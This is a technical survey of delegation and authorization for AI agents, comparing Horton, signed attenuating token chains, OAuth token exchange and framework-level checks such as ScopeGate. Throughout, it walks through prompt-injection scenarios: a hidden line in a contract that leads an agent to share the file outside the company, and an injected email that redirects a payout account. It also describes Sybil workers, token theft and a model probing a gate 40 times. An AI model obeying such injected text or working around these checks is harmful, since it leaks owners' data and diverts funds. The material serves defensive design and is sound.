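Capability designers prefer different kinds of revocation. In Karp's *Delegation technologies* (2026), another mailing-list discussion, Miller says he favours "transitive selective revocation", with Horton as an example, while his colleague Kris Kowal emphasises revoking everything downstream, which arguably makes the interface simpler. Kowal replies that he expects to have both soon. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that revokes a capability and all its descendants.

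### First connections and ways around the protocol

Horton takes the first connections as given. If the store gives an impostor the stub labeled "orchestrator", it will attribute everything the impostor does to the real orchestrator. It will also record every worker the impostor introduces as one the orchestrator introduced. The log will be wrong even if every later step of the protocol runs correctly.

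There is no settled way to establish that first identity for an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US standards agency NIST, lists questions for public comment, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Horton's co-author Alan Karp edits, doubt that agents built on language models can keep secrets, since a clever enough prompt might get an agent to reveal its private key.

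Horton partly addresses this, because the secret is the Be object and only the wrapper code needs it. A model that produces text can't give away an object reference by typing it out. Between companies, though, a cryptographic key would probably have to replace the Be object, and the designers would have to keep that key out of anything the model can read.

Even with an honest identity, the orchestrator can bypass the protocol by sharing its own stub or relaying the worker's requests, and the store can't detect either. The orchestrator's name in the log then identifies whom to hold responsible, which is all Horton guarantees, but not which agent chose the action.

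Forbidding delegation makes this worse. Bucci and colleagues call such bans an anti-pattern, because people and agents get around them by sharing credentials or relaying requests, and both keep the audit trail from showing who was responsible. Similarly, if the document store refuses introductions at LC, the worker can still get the contract through the orchestrator, but the store no longer has the worker's name. Bucci and colleagues describe an experimental system, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, that warned users when a delegation broke company policy and let them justify it, which removed the reason to share credentials. For the document store, it would usually make sense to accept the introduction and limit the new stub.

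### Workers that the orchestrator creates

The worker could also be a pseudonym for the orchestrator. This is an attack in Horton's original setting, which has three mutually suspicious parties, but it is close to the normal arrangement with AI agents because orchestrators often start their own workers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a separate identity for each agent and makes the orchestrator responsible for providing one when it starts an agent.

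In Horton, an orchestrator that did this could keep a copy of the worker's Be and act as the worker. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, the store should therefore keep holding the orchestrator responsible. The name "worker" would still help the orchestrator's owner sort through the logs.

Shutting off such a worker achieves very little:

```
09:14:33   worker-1       share       contract, outside address
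09:20:00   (the store shuts off worker-1)
09:20:05   orchestrator   introduce   worker-2
09:20:07   worker-2       share       contract, outside address
```

Bucci and colleagues make the same point about agent identifiers in general, noting that blocking one doesn't protect you from a malicious party who can start another agent with the same behaviour. Per-name limits fail in the same way. If the store allows each worker ten reads, an orchestrator with fifty workers gets five hundred.

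*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a Sybil attack, in which one agent presents itself as many. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

The store can handle this by tracing its record of introductions back from the worker to a party it knows independently, and applying its limits and penalties to that party. To count the worker separately, the store needs evidence from another source. A platform outside the orchestrator's control could start the workers, hold their Be objects and tell the store their identities directly. The orchestrator could then no longer act as the worker, but it would still write the worker's instructions, so I would hesitate to call the worker independent in any ordinary sense.

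Bucci and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent that exists for minutes or seconds can never be the responsible party. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave it the task, or perhaps on the providers of the model and tools. They also say that responsibility tracking loses practically all its benefit because nobody can punish an agent, particularly a short-lived one. This seems too pessimistic where a company stands behind the agent. The store can stop dealing with that company, and the draft itself acknowledges that a company whose agents often get "fired" will try to make them behave better.

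### What the worker's name doesn't show

Even if the worker is independent and the store's log is accurate, the entry for the leak could have several explanations. The worker may have obeyed the hidden line in the contract. The orchestrator may have told it to send the file, perhaps at the user's request. The model may have made a mistake, or the worker's operator may have programmed the worker to steal documents. In each case the store receives the same `share` request through the same stub.

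The store's log shows that the worker read the contract two seconds earlier, but the worker would probably have read it in all of these cases. Any instruction from the orchestrator went directly to the worker, so a record of it would be in their logs, not the store's.

Nian and colleagues distinguish who had permission to act from who caused an outcome, and consider the second question largely open for chains of agents. They report on Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records identified the calling agent and its session but not the full delegation chain behind the call. Horton's introductions would show who gave access to whom, but not why the worker used that access as it did.

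*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) says that prompt injection and harmful mistakes are hard to tell apart afterwards without traces of the agent's decisions. He, Zhu and colleagues point out in *AttriGuard* (2026) that a compromised model can invent a justification for what it did, so asking the agent isn't a reliable substitute for those traces.

AttriGuard instead runs the agent again, keeping the earlier history fixed but rewriting the outside content to weaken any instructions in it. It then checks whether the agent still proposes essentially the same tool call. If the worker no longer tries to share the contract once the hidden line is weakened, that line probably caused the request. *CausalArmor* (Kim et al., 2026) uses a related test that leaves out one input at a time and compares the influence of the user's request with that of each untrusted passage.

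He et al. built AttriGuard to block attacks as they happen, and they measured how often attacks succeeded, meaning that the agent's actions achieved the attacker's task. No fixed attack succeeded across four models and two benchmarks. When attackers knew the defence and could optimise against it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5. These results don't show how accurately the method would identify the cause of a past incident, although the same kind of test could provide evidence.

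The document store couldn't run the test because it lacks the worker's model and the full record of what the worker had read. The worker's operator has both, but also has an interest in the result. Even if the operator ran the test, some cases would remain unclear. If the user had told the worker to carry out whatever tasks the contract listed, the user would arguably have permitted the hidden line. AttriGuard (He et al.) does not try to prevent such cases.

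### The 2025 exchange on audit and non-repudiation

In the September 2025 discussion that Shapiro started, capability researchers argued about how much anyone can establish from a log. Shapiro suggested that the principal should be the collection of capabilities a user gets at login, and that each collection should have a label for audits. The security engineer Ben Laurie objected that if a million dollars had gone missing, hearing that "it was this bag of caps" wouldn't help him find out who took it.

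Another participant explained that each user's collection would have its own label. Karp pointed out that users can share their login credentials, so a label can't establish who acted. In his view, "you can only know who to hold responsible". Laurie accepted that he had misunderstood the proposal. He agreed that nobody can know for certain who made a computer do something, but added that auditors don't want to hear this. Karp answered that auditors just want someone to blame, and that a user who shared their credentials is the one to blame.

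Raoul Duke, another participant, didn't want to take the blame for something done with stolen credentials. Karp asked whether he shouldn't accept it if he had clicked on a phishing link, and Duke replied that even security professionals make such mistakes. A worker that obeys a hidden line in a contract raises much the same problem. Its operator may be the right party to hold responsible even if the operator didn't intend the leak, and the store might reasonably treat a careless operator differently from a thief.

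Miller brought Horton into the discussion by distinguishing three kinds of responsibility: the caller's, the called object's and the introducer's. This is more detailed than one name per log entry, but it still concerns whom to hold responsible and doesn't answer Laurie's question about who made the computer act.

Karp thought certificates assign responsibility more directly because they can carry the necessary identifiers themselves. Miller replied that Horton also works on top of a certificate-based capability system. When Karp added that certificates have an advantage in auditability, Miller asked whether he meant non-repudiation, evidence that lets one party prove to an outsider what another did. At least for its own messages, Horton provides non-repudiation only if the underlying capability system does.

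Karp distinguishes non-repudiation from auditing. Non-repudiation usually concerns two parties, as when Alice proves to a judge that Bob is responsible for something. An audit usually involves a third party that monitors many others, and it may omit the details of an interaction for privacy. Miller's last reply was that Horton already supports auditing if the auditor is willing to believe each party's repudiable records, which another party could plausibly deny.

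Suppose the store's log contains the worker's `share` request and the worker's log doesn't. An auditor can see that one log is wrong or incomplete, but can't tell which, because each party writes its own. Linking the store's entries with cryptographic hashes would help show whether someone had changed them later, but wouldn't show that the worker had sent the request. For that, the store would need a message signed by the worker, covering the method, the contract and the outside address.

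Miller and colleagues deliberately left non-repudiation out of Horton. Their 2007 paper says they let parties log false data about whom to blame "to avoid non-repudiation", and cites research on deniable authentication, in which the recipient of a message can be sure who sent it but can't prove it to anyone else. Organisations that deploy AI agents may want the opposite. Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and connect those actions to a human's authorisation. Signatures would provide part of that, but a signature proves only that someone used the worker's key. If the orchestrator created the worker and kept a copy of the key, it could have signed the request itself.

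## Signed delegation chains: the Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft

Horton needs the document store to take part in every introduction. A signed delegation chain avoids this by carrying the record of delegation inside the credential. The orchestrator signs a statement giving the worker part of its access and sends it to the worker, along with the statement that gave the orchestrator its own access. The worker presents both to the store, which may have no prior record of the worker. The store can check the signatures to trace how the access reached the worker and determine how much of it remains.

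Niyikiza (2026) works this out in detail for AI agents in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, an internet draft. Internet drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft's main ideas are older, and it builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without giving it their password.

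### SPKI, macaroons and Biscuit

SPKI, the certificate scheme from 1999, grants authority to a public key instead of a named person. Whoever has the matching private key can use the authority and, if the certificate allows, sign another certificate passing some of it to a second key. A verifier works out what the last key may do by intersecting the permissions and validity periods along the chain. Suppose the orchestrator may read two files until ten o'clock and signs a certificate that lets the worker read those two and a third until noon. The worker can still read only the two files, and only until ten.

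Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow by adding a condition, called a caveat. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a text:

```
tag0 = HMAC(store's secret key, "access to the deals folder")
tag1 = HMAC(tag0, "only contract.docx")
tag2 = HMAC(tag1, "before 09:24")
```

The orchestrator gives the worker all three texts but only the last tag, `tag2`. The worker can add a fourth condition by using `tag2` as the key, but it can't remove the third because that requires `tag1`, which it can't compute from `tag2`. The store recomputes the tags from its secret key and compares the last one with the one it received.

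When Niyikiza announced the draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked why it didn't use macaroons. Niyikiza replied that the tokens are meant to cross organisational boundaries, where the party checking a token often isn't the one that issued it. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a parallel draft, explains that this is difficult with macaroons because everyone who checks one needs the secret key, which also lets them create macaroons.

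Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so a verifier can check them without being able to issue them. They express permissions in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so each verifier has to run a logic engine to evaluate them. Niyikiza adds that people commonly use Biscuits as bearer credentials, which work for anyone with a copy. Macaroons don't require proof of who is presenting them either. A log of such tokens would show what access was used but would be weak evidence of who used it.

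### Karp's certificates and Miller's reply

In the 2025 discussion that Shapiro started, Karp described a certificate scheme for assigning responsibility. Each certificate includes an identifier for the delegate that is meaningful to the delegator. The delegator issues each certificate to a different public key, which the delegate can use to keep track of who gave it access.

In Karp's example, Alice creates Carol and delegates access to Bob, who delegates it to Dave. If Alice is the store's operator, Carol the contract, Bob the orchestrator and Dave the worker, the certificates might look like this:

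| Certificate | Signed with | Issued to | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the store operator's key | K0 | "me" |
| First delegation | K0 | K1 | "summary agent" |
| Second delegation | K1 | K2 | "formatter, job 12" |

When the worker uses the contract, a verifier controlled by the store's operator follows the chain. The operator doesn't need to know what "formatter, job 12" means. If the worker misuses the contract, the operator holds the orchestrator responsible, and the orchestrator can look up job 12 and hold the worker responsible. If the worker has a complaint about the contract itself, it sees that it used K2 and so complains to the orchestrator, which then complains to the store's operator.

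Miller had been wary of using certificates for this. He had warned that assigning responsibility from other information in the certificates, below the level of object capabilities, probably breaks Horton's logic, and had asked for an example whose outcome differed from Horton's and wasn't clearly worse. After Karp set out the scheme, Miller called it "certainly close to the Horton logic, if not identical". He said he had no time to look for differences and asked the others whether they knew of any, particularly in security. Karp credited the idea of certificate capabilities to SPKI and said he wouldn't be surprised if the two approaches were equivalent.

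They seem to agree on whom to blame as long as the store knows the worker only through the orchestrator. Horton also lets the store blame the worker directly once it has independent evidence about the worker, but Karp's short description doesn't include this step. They also differ in when the store learns about the worker. A Horton store learns during the introduction and can refuse the worker then. With certificates, the store first learns when a request arrives, so it never learns about delegates that don't use their access.

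### A chain of three tokens

An Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) is a signed record that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may pass to them. A root issuer, such as the company's authorization server, signs the first token in a chain. Each holder can then derive a narrower token for someone else without contacting the issuer. The enforcement point, which could be the store or a gateway in front of it, needs the issuer's public key in advance. Niyikiza calls this key the trust anchor.

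Suppose the store has two tools. `read_file` takes a path and the number of pages to return, and `share_file` takes a path and a recipient. The company's server issues a root token to the orchestrator, the orchestrator derives one for the worker, and the worker derives one for a third agent that checks clause numbers:

| | Root token | Worker's token | Checker's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | the company's server | the orchestrator | the worker |
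| Holder | the orchestrator | the worker | the checker |
| Depth, and maximum depth | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Issued | 09:13:50 | 09:14:30 | 09:15:00 |
| Expires | 10:13:50 | 09:24:30 | 09:17:00 |
| `read_file`: path | contract or template | contract | contract |
| `read_file`: pages per call | up to 200 | up to 60 | up to 10 |
| `share_file`: path | contract | no access | no access |
| `share_file`: recipient | anyone | no access | no access |

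In simplified form, the worker's token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "fingerprint of the orchestrator's key",
  "iat": "09:14:30",
  "exp": "09:24:30",
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "hash of the root token",
  "cnf": "the worker's public key",
  "tools": {
    "read_file": {
      "path":  {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "/deals/contract.docx"},
      "pages": {"constraint_type": "range", "max": 60}
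    }
  }
}
```

The token identifies the worker holding it only by a public key, so whoever deploys the system has to match keys to agents and companies. Niyikiza omits OAuth's usual subject field because a delegator could write anything there and the protocol couldn't check it. Deployers can add a label like Karp's "formatter, job 12", but the standard checks ignore it.

The checker's token is a valid derivation. It allows the same file, fewer pages and less time. It is at the maximum delegation depth, so the checker can't delegate further.

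Now suppose the worker has read the hidden line in the contract and obeys it. It derives a different token for the checker:

```
read_file:    path = contract,  pages up to 10
share_file:   path = contract,  recipient = outside address
```

The worker can sign this token with a genuine signature and a correct depth and expiry time. But when the checker presents it, the enforcement point compares it with the worker's token, finds no `share_file` there, and rejects the whole chain. This happens even though the root token allows sharing, because the enforcement point compares each token with its immediate parent. SPKI would have dropped the extra permission through intersection, but here even a request to read the contract fails.

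### The six invariants

Niyikiza defines six rules, called invariants, that every chain has to satisfy:

| Invariant | Rule |
|---|---|
| I1, delegation authority | The holder of the parent token signs the derived token. |
| I2, depth | The depth rises by exactly one and stays within the maximum. A derived token can lower the maximum but not raise it. |
| I3, lifetime | A derived token expires no later than its parent and has an issue time no earlier than its parent's. |
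| I4, capability | A derived token allows no tool or argument value that its parent forbids. |
| I5, linkage | A derived token includes a hash of its parent. |
| I6, possession | Whoever presents the chain proves control of the key in the last token. |

I4 is what makes the chain a record of narrowing authority. If C(T) is the set of calls that token T allows, including their arguments, then the rule is C(child) ⊆ C(parent). Applied to each pair in turn, it gives

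C(checker's token) ⊆ C(worker's token) ⊆ C(root token).

An enforcement point tests this by comparing the constraints, since there may be infinitely many calls to list. For example, a maximum of 10 pages is narrower than a maximum of 60, and one exact path is narrower than a list that contains it. The draft defines nine constraint types, including ranges, lists of allowed or excluded values, and combinations of other constraints, and specifies which types may replace which.

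Adding a constraint can make a derived token invalid. Suppose `read_file` also takes a `format` argument, and the worker wants to derive a token that requires the format to be plain text. The enforcement point must reject that token. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, callers have to supply every argument it lists and no others. The worker's token lists only `path` and `pages`, so it forbids `format`, and the derived token would require an argument that its parent forbids. The orchestrator should have included `format` from the start, with a wildcard that allows any value.

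The rules also reject some derivations that are narrower than the parent. If the parent allows up to 60 pages, a derived token can't replace the range with a list containing 5 and 10, although the parent accepts both numbers. Niyikiza doesn't list that replacement as permitted, and enforcement points must reject everything unlisted. This makes derivation somewhat less flexible, but independent implementations should reach the same answer.

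Niyikiza describes I4 as the new part of the design, while the other invariants use well-established techniques. Alloy, a tool that searches small models for counterexamples, found none for the set-based constraints with up to eight constraints and eight values. This is useful evidence but does not rule out counterexamples in larger cases, and the formal verification was still in progress in June 2026.

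The need for I5 is less obvious because I1 already checks who signed each token. Suppose the orchestrator is summarising the same contract for two users, with a separate root token for each job, and derives the worker's token from the first user's root token. If the second root token allows at least as much for at least as long, the worker could place its token under that one and still pass every other check. The store would then trace a leak to the wrong user. The hash prevents this because it matches only one parent. Horton needs an introducer's name on each stub to resolve a similar ambiguity.

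### Using a token

The worker can't use its token merely by presenting it. For every call, it signs a short proof with its private key:

```
{
  "jti": "a fresh random identifier",
  "iat": "09:14:33",
  "aat_id": "identifier of the worker's token",
  "aat_tool": "read_file",
  "aat_aud": "the document store",
  "hta": {"path": "/deals/contract.docx", "pages": 40}
}
```

Someone who copies the token from a log or a model's context can't make a new proof without the key. The proof also covers the exact arguments, so nobody can change the path on the way to the store. If the store keeps the chain and the proof, and only the worker has the key, the store has the kind of signed evidence needed for non-repudiation. Niyikiza says the protocol assumes that parties don't share private keys across a delegation.

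The enforcement point starts with the root token and works towards the last one, known as the leaf. This sketch leaves out size limits and format checks:

```
def verify(chain, trust_anchors, tool, args, proof):
    root, leaf = chain[0], chain[-1]
    require signed_by(root, trust_anchors)
    require root.depth == 0 and now < root.expires
    for parent, child in neighbouring_pairs(chain):
        require signed_by(child, parent.holder_key)                   # I1
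        require child.depth == parent.depth + 1                       # I2
        require child.depth <= child.max_depth <= parent.max_depth    # I2
        require now < child.expires <= parent.expires                 # I3
        require parent.issued <= child.issued                         # I3
        require no_broader(child.tools, parent.tools)                 # I4
        require child.parent_hash == hash(parent)                     # I5
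    require allows(leaf, tool, args)
    require signed_by(proof, leaf.holder_key)                         # I6
    require matches(proof, leaf, tool, args) and is_recent(proof)
    permit
```

This needs no network calls. The orchestrator can send the worker's token with the formatting request, so the worker can start after one message trip, compared with seven in a Horton introduction.

This shifts the overhead to individual calls. A chain of three tokens requires four signature checks, three for the tokens and one for the proof, and the worker or checker has to send its whole chain with each request. Niyikiza puts a typical token at 1 to 4 kilobytes, so three take up 3 to 12 kilobytes. Many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers, so Niyikiza recommends putting the chain in the request body. Anyone who receives the chain can also read the tools, file paths and delegation structure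 in it, because the issuer and holders sign the tokens but don't encrypt them.

### Token exchange and its actor claims

OAuth already has a way to record delegation. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard from 2020, an agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a new one, possibly with less access. The new token can list the parties involved in nested `act` (actor) claims:

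```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker",
    "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}
  }
}
```

This record clearly shows that the worker is acting for the user and that the orchestrator acted before it. It is the log line the company wanted, and it names the parties, whereas an AAT identifies them only by their keys. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) likewise uses `act` for the agent that performs an action and `sub` for the principal.

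But the token doesn't contain the orchestrator's earlier permissions. The store can verify that the worker may read, but not whether the orchestrator could read, share, or do neither. The server may well have checked the orchestrator's permissions before issuing the token, but the store has to trust that it did. The earlier actors in the list are also informational, so the store shouldn't base access decisions on them.

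An AAT store has to trust the root issuer, but it can check every later delegation itself. This is more useful between companies, where there may be no server that everyone trusts to judge each step. Within one company, the store already trusts the authorization server, and sending each delegation through that server lets it refuse or log the delegation. However, each delegation then requires a round trip, which fails if the server is down.

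### What the enforcement point still has to do

The guarantees depend on the enforcement point performing every check. If it checks only the leaf token, a worker can give itself any tool. It must also deny any request with a constraint type it doesn't recognise, because skipping the constraint would remove an intended limit. This can cause practical problems. Niyikiza gives the example of an added constraint type that limits access to one folder. A store that doesn't support that type would have to refuse otherwise valid tokens that use it.

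By default, the enforcement point accepts a proof whose timestamp is within 30 seconds of its own clock, so someone who captures a proof can replay it for up to about a minute. This is mostly harmless when the request reads a file. For `share_file`, or anything else with side effects, the enforcement point must store the identifiers of proofs it has accepted and reject repeats. If the company runs two gateways, they must share these records or require each proof to name the gateway it is for. Detecting replays may therefore require a network connection, even though checking the chain does not.

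The tool must also match the arguments to the right resource. The token allows `/deals/contract.docx`, but if someone replaces that file with the payroll spreadsheet, the request will still match the token. A Horton reference leads to a particular object, so renaming files doesn't change which object it reaches.

A token also doesn't limit how often an agent calls a tool or in what order. The worker's 60-page limit applies to each call, so the worker can read a 600-page contract in ten calls if the tool lets it continue from where it stopped. Niyikiza recommends rate limits, logs and behavioural monitoring for this.

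A more serious weakness is that a valid chain can carry out an injected instruction. In the example, the root token lets the orchestrator share the contract with anyone. Suppose the orchestrator, instead of the worker, obeys the hidden line and derives this token for the worker:

```
share_file:   path = contract,  recipient = outside address
```

The derived token is much narrower than the root token and satisfies all six invariants. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misdirected agent in the middle of a chain can narrow access in ways that serve an attacker. The company could have prevented the leak by listing acceptable recipients in the root token, but no one can tell from the chain that the orchestrator had no good reason to share the file.

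The Agent Identity Protocol, another design for delegation between agents, adds a stated purpose at each hop. An investigator might then notice that a token with the purpose "format the contract" allows sharing with an outside address. But the delegator writes the purpose, so a compromised orchestrator could write "send to outside counsel" instead. Judging whether a request serves its purpose is also harder than comparing two numbers.

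The draft limits delegation mainly through a maximum depth. A low maximum reduces the number of agents whose choices the store has to trust. But Niyikiza warns against setting it too low, because agents that can't derive narrower tokens may reuse broad ones instead. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) argues against outright bans on delegation, and Niyikiza thanks Karp for reviewing the draft's treatment of depth.

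### Stolen keys and revocation

If someone steals the worker's private key at 09:16 and has a copy of its chain, they can read the contract as often as they like until 09:24:30, but they can't share it or open the template. They can derive tokens for keys of their own, but those tokens also expire by 09:24:30. The orchestrator's key would give the thief more power, letting them share the contract with anyone until 10:13:50.

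Madden objected that deriving an AAT removes nothing, so the parent token stays valid, and asked what prevents an agent further down the chain from replaying it. A macaroon prevents this because its recipient never gets the tag for the broader version. Niyikiza answered that using the parent requires the parent holder's key, and that the parent stays valid by design because an orchestrator often has to delegate to several workers while continuing its own work. This answers the replay question, but the worker and the checker both receive a copy of the root token as part of their chains, so a thief who obtains the orchestrator's key may easily find a token to use with it. Niyikiza agreed that AATs lack the macaroon's protection and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

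Version 01 provides no way to revoke an individual token. Niyikiza considers this an inherent drawback of verifying tokens offline and recommends short lifetimes, with leaf tokens lasting about as long as a single tool call. But the root token, which carries the most authority, has to last for the whole task, so it stays valid longest.

A companion document could add cascading revocation, which would invalidate a token and everything derived from it. This might be easier for a store to implement than revocation in Horton. Every chain includes all its earlier tokens, so the store only needs to keep a list of revoked identifiers and refuse any chain that contains one. It wouldn't need a record in advance of which agents the orchestrator had brought in.

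Removing the orchestrator while letting the worker finish would be harder. The store would have to reject the orchestrator's token as a leaf but accept it as the worker's parent. The orchestrator could then keep its access by deriving a new token for another key of its own. Rejecting tokens issued after the removal wouldn't reliably stop this, because the orchestrator sets the issue time and can backdate it as far as the root token's. The store could accept only derived tokens it had seen before the removal, but it would have to record them, and a worker that hadn't yet used its token would lose access. Horton's store can remove the orchestrator alone more easily because it created the worker's stub itself.

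### Status and rival drafts

Niyikiza published version 00 of the draft in March 2026 and version 01 on 15 June. Version 01 expires on 17 December. The draft is an individual submission, with no formal standing as a standard and no IETF group responsible for it. The IETF's mailing-list index (2026) shows participants discussing an announcement of version 02 in early November, and Niyikiza called a side meeting about the tokens at the IETF meeting in San Francisco that month. Tenuo has a reference implementation that derives tokens and verifies chains.

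Several other drafts address the same problem. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mostly from Huawei, also lets a client narrow a token and sign it over to another client's key without contacting the server. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in an HTTP header and requires the verifier to check every link. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), with contributors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, adds a verifiable record of delegations to ordinary OAuth tokens. The parallel draft *Agent Delegation Chain* shares Niyikiza's approach, and the plan is for the two to converge.

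*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposed "delegation capability tokens" in February 2026, a month before the first version of Niyikiza's draft. Niyikiza cites the paper for its argument that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust within set limits.

Other groups are working on related problems. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, covers how an agent gets access on its own behalf and excludes access on behalf of a user. Flanagan's guide to the proposals, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), notes that two independent ones are both called AAuth. The OAuth group has also been re-examining its assumptions, but Flanagan cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussing a draft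 doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Niyikiza's. It combines existing mechanisms, rather than defining a new token format, to provide cascading revocation in real time. That would suit the company better if it needed to cut off a compromised orchestrator immediately, but a revocation can't reach a store that is offline.

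## What common agent frameworks check when a tool is called

A credential limits an agent only if some component checks it when the agent acts. In most agent systems, each action goes through a framework, a library such as LangChain that gives the model a list of tools, reads its reply and runs whichever tool the reply names. Two audits in 2026 found that, by default, frameworks check little beyond the tool's name and the format of its arguments before running it.

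*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Tool exposure, which the paper calls capability gating, determines which tools the model can call. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may go ahead, given its arguments, the user and the session.

Suppose an online shop gives its support agent a tool called `update_payout_account`, which sets the account that receives the shop's earnings. The tool takes an account number as text and uses the shop's payment key, so the model can choose any account. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with file names.

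### One payout call

The agent reads an email, apparently from the finance department, asking it to update the payout account. The model replies with this tool call:

```
name:  update_payout_account
args:  account = "acct_ATTACKER_999"
```

In LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of steps, a component called ToolNode then does roughly this:

```
tool = tools_by_name.get(call.name)      # does this tool exist?
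validate(call.args, tool.schema)         # is the account a string?
tool.run(call.args)                      # change the account
```

The framework runs the tool because the tool exists and the account is a string. It doesn't check whether the shop owns the account. Mellafe Zuvic sent this call through LangChain's normal dispatch code, using a fixed model output and a simulated payment system, and the tool switched the payouts to the attacker's account. A companion test gave the same result in LlamaIndex.

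The audit covered particular public versions of three products:

| Product | What limits the agent by default | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | the list of tools and, usually, the format of arguments | whether this call may use these values |
| LlamaIndex | the list of tools | the same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | a list of allowed actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | the amount, customer, payment and redirect address in each call |

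Mellafe Zuvic describes these as design choices that leave the check to the developer, not as vulnerabilities. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote service, which may check more than the public code does.

The missing check matters only if models make unauthorized calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic counted an attack as successful if the model attempted an unauthorized call or output a planted marker, even though the test environment blocked any real effect. The average success rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The wording of the attack made a large difference. When the injected text presented the action as part of the user's task, the rate for GLM-4.7 rose from 28.3% to 100%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and one author wrote all the scenarios, so the averages are a rough guide at best.

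### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an enforcement point between the model and the tools. In simplified form:

```
def decide(tool, args, context, policy):
    try:
        if tool not in policy.tools: return DENY               # scope
        rule = policy.tools[tool]
        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_args:
            if args[name] not in allowed: return DENY          # authorization
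        if rule.money:
            amount = args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return DENY                                    # money ceiling
        if rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_key and not context.key:
            return DENY                                        # idempotency
        return ALLOW
    except any error: return DENY                              # default deny
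```

The payout call passes the scope check because the policy lists `update_payout_account`. It fails the authorization check because the policy allows only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate denies the call, so the tool never runs.

If the account had been correct, the money check wouldn't have applied, since the call contains no amount. The idempotency check could then have required a key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The last check, default deny, blocks any call that hasn't passed the others, including one that causes an error in ScopeGate.

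The checks depend on a policy that the model can't influence. If the agent could add "verified" accounts after reading its email, the attacker's message could change both the call and the rule meant to stop it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars any policy element that comes from model output, even indirectly or in advance, which rules out asking a model to draft the list of accounts.

An earlier prototype had a bug in the money check. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation with a special value called NaN, "not a number", and any comparison of size with NaN is false. The prototype used a simple comparison, along these lines:

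```
if amount > ceiling: return DENY      # NaN > 500 is false, so the call passes
```

The current version checks whether the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it rejects NaN. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with a set of 48 attacks, which also included look-alike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names and missing keys. The corrected version allowed none of the attacks.

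In another test, a model tried 40 times to get around ScopeGate, which gave it a reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the 2 harmless ones. The other 9 calls were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of wrongful denials.

These zeros are not very surprising, because the check only tests whether an account number is on the list, and the wording of an attack can't change the result. More likely failures are coding errors, such as the NaN bug, and gaps in the policy. For example, ScopeGate's published algorithm checks only the arguments that the operator has listed, so if the operator forgets to restrict the redirect address, the model can use any address.

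ScopeGate checks that an idempotency key is present, but the payment service must detect reused keys. The money ceiling applies to each call separately, so an agent could issue many refunds just below it. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on totals across calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

ScopeGate also doesn't track delegation. Its published algorithm uses the context only to look for an idempotency key, so an orchestrator and its worker get the same decision on the same call unless the operator writes a separate policy for each.

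### Four threats and eight requirements

The second audit, *Delegation Without Trust* by Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), examines whether an agent can exceed the authority delegated to it when an attacker completely controls the model's output. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what agents can do, so they have a commercial interest in finding that frameworks lack such controls.

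They consider four threats, shown here with the earlier contract example:

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| T1, confused deputy | The orchestrator is allowed to share the contract, and a hidden line tricks it into sharing it with an attacker. |
| T2, token theft | Someone copies the worker's token from a log and uses it from another machine. |
| T3, privilege escalation | An injected instruction leads the worker to open the payroll folder. |
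| T4, compromised sub-agent | An attacker takes over the worker, which has all the orchestrator's access. |

From these threats they derive eight requirements. The table also gives their two ratings of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. One rating is from their comparison of frameworks and the other from their comparison of standards:

| Requirement | Meaning | MCP among frameworks | MCP among standards |
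|---|---|---|---|
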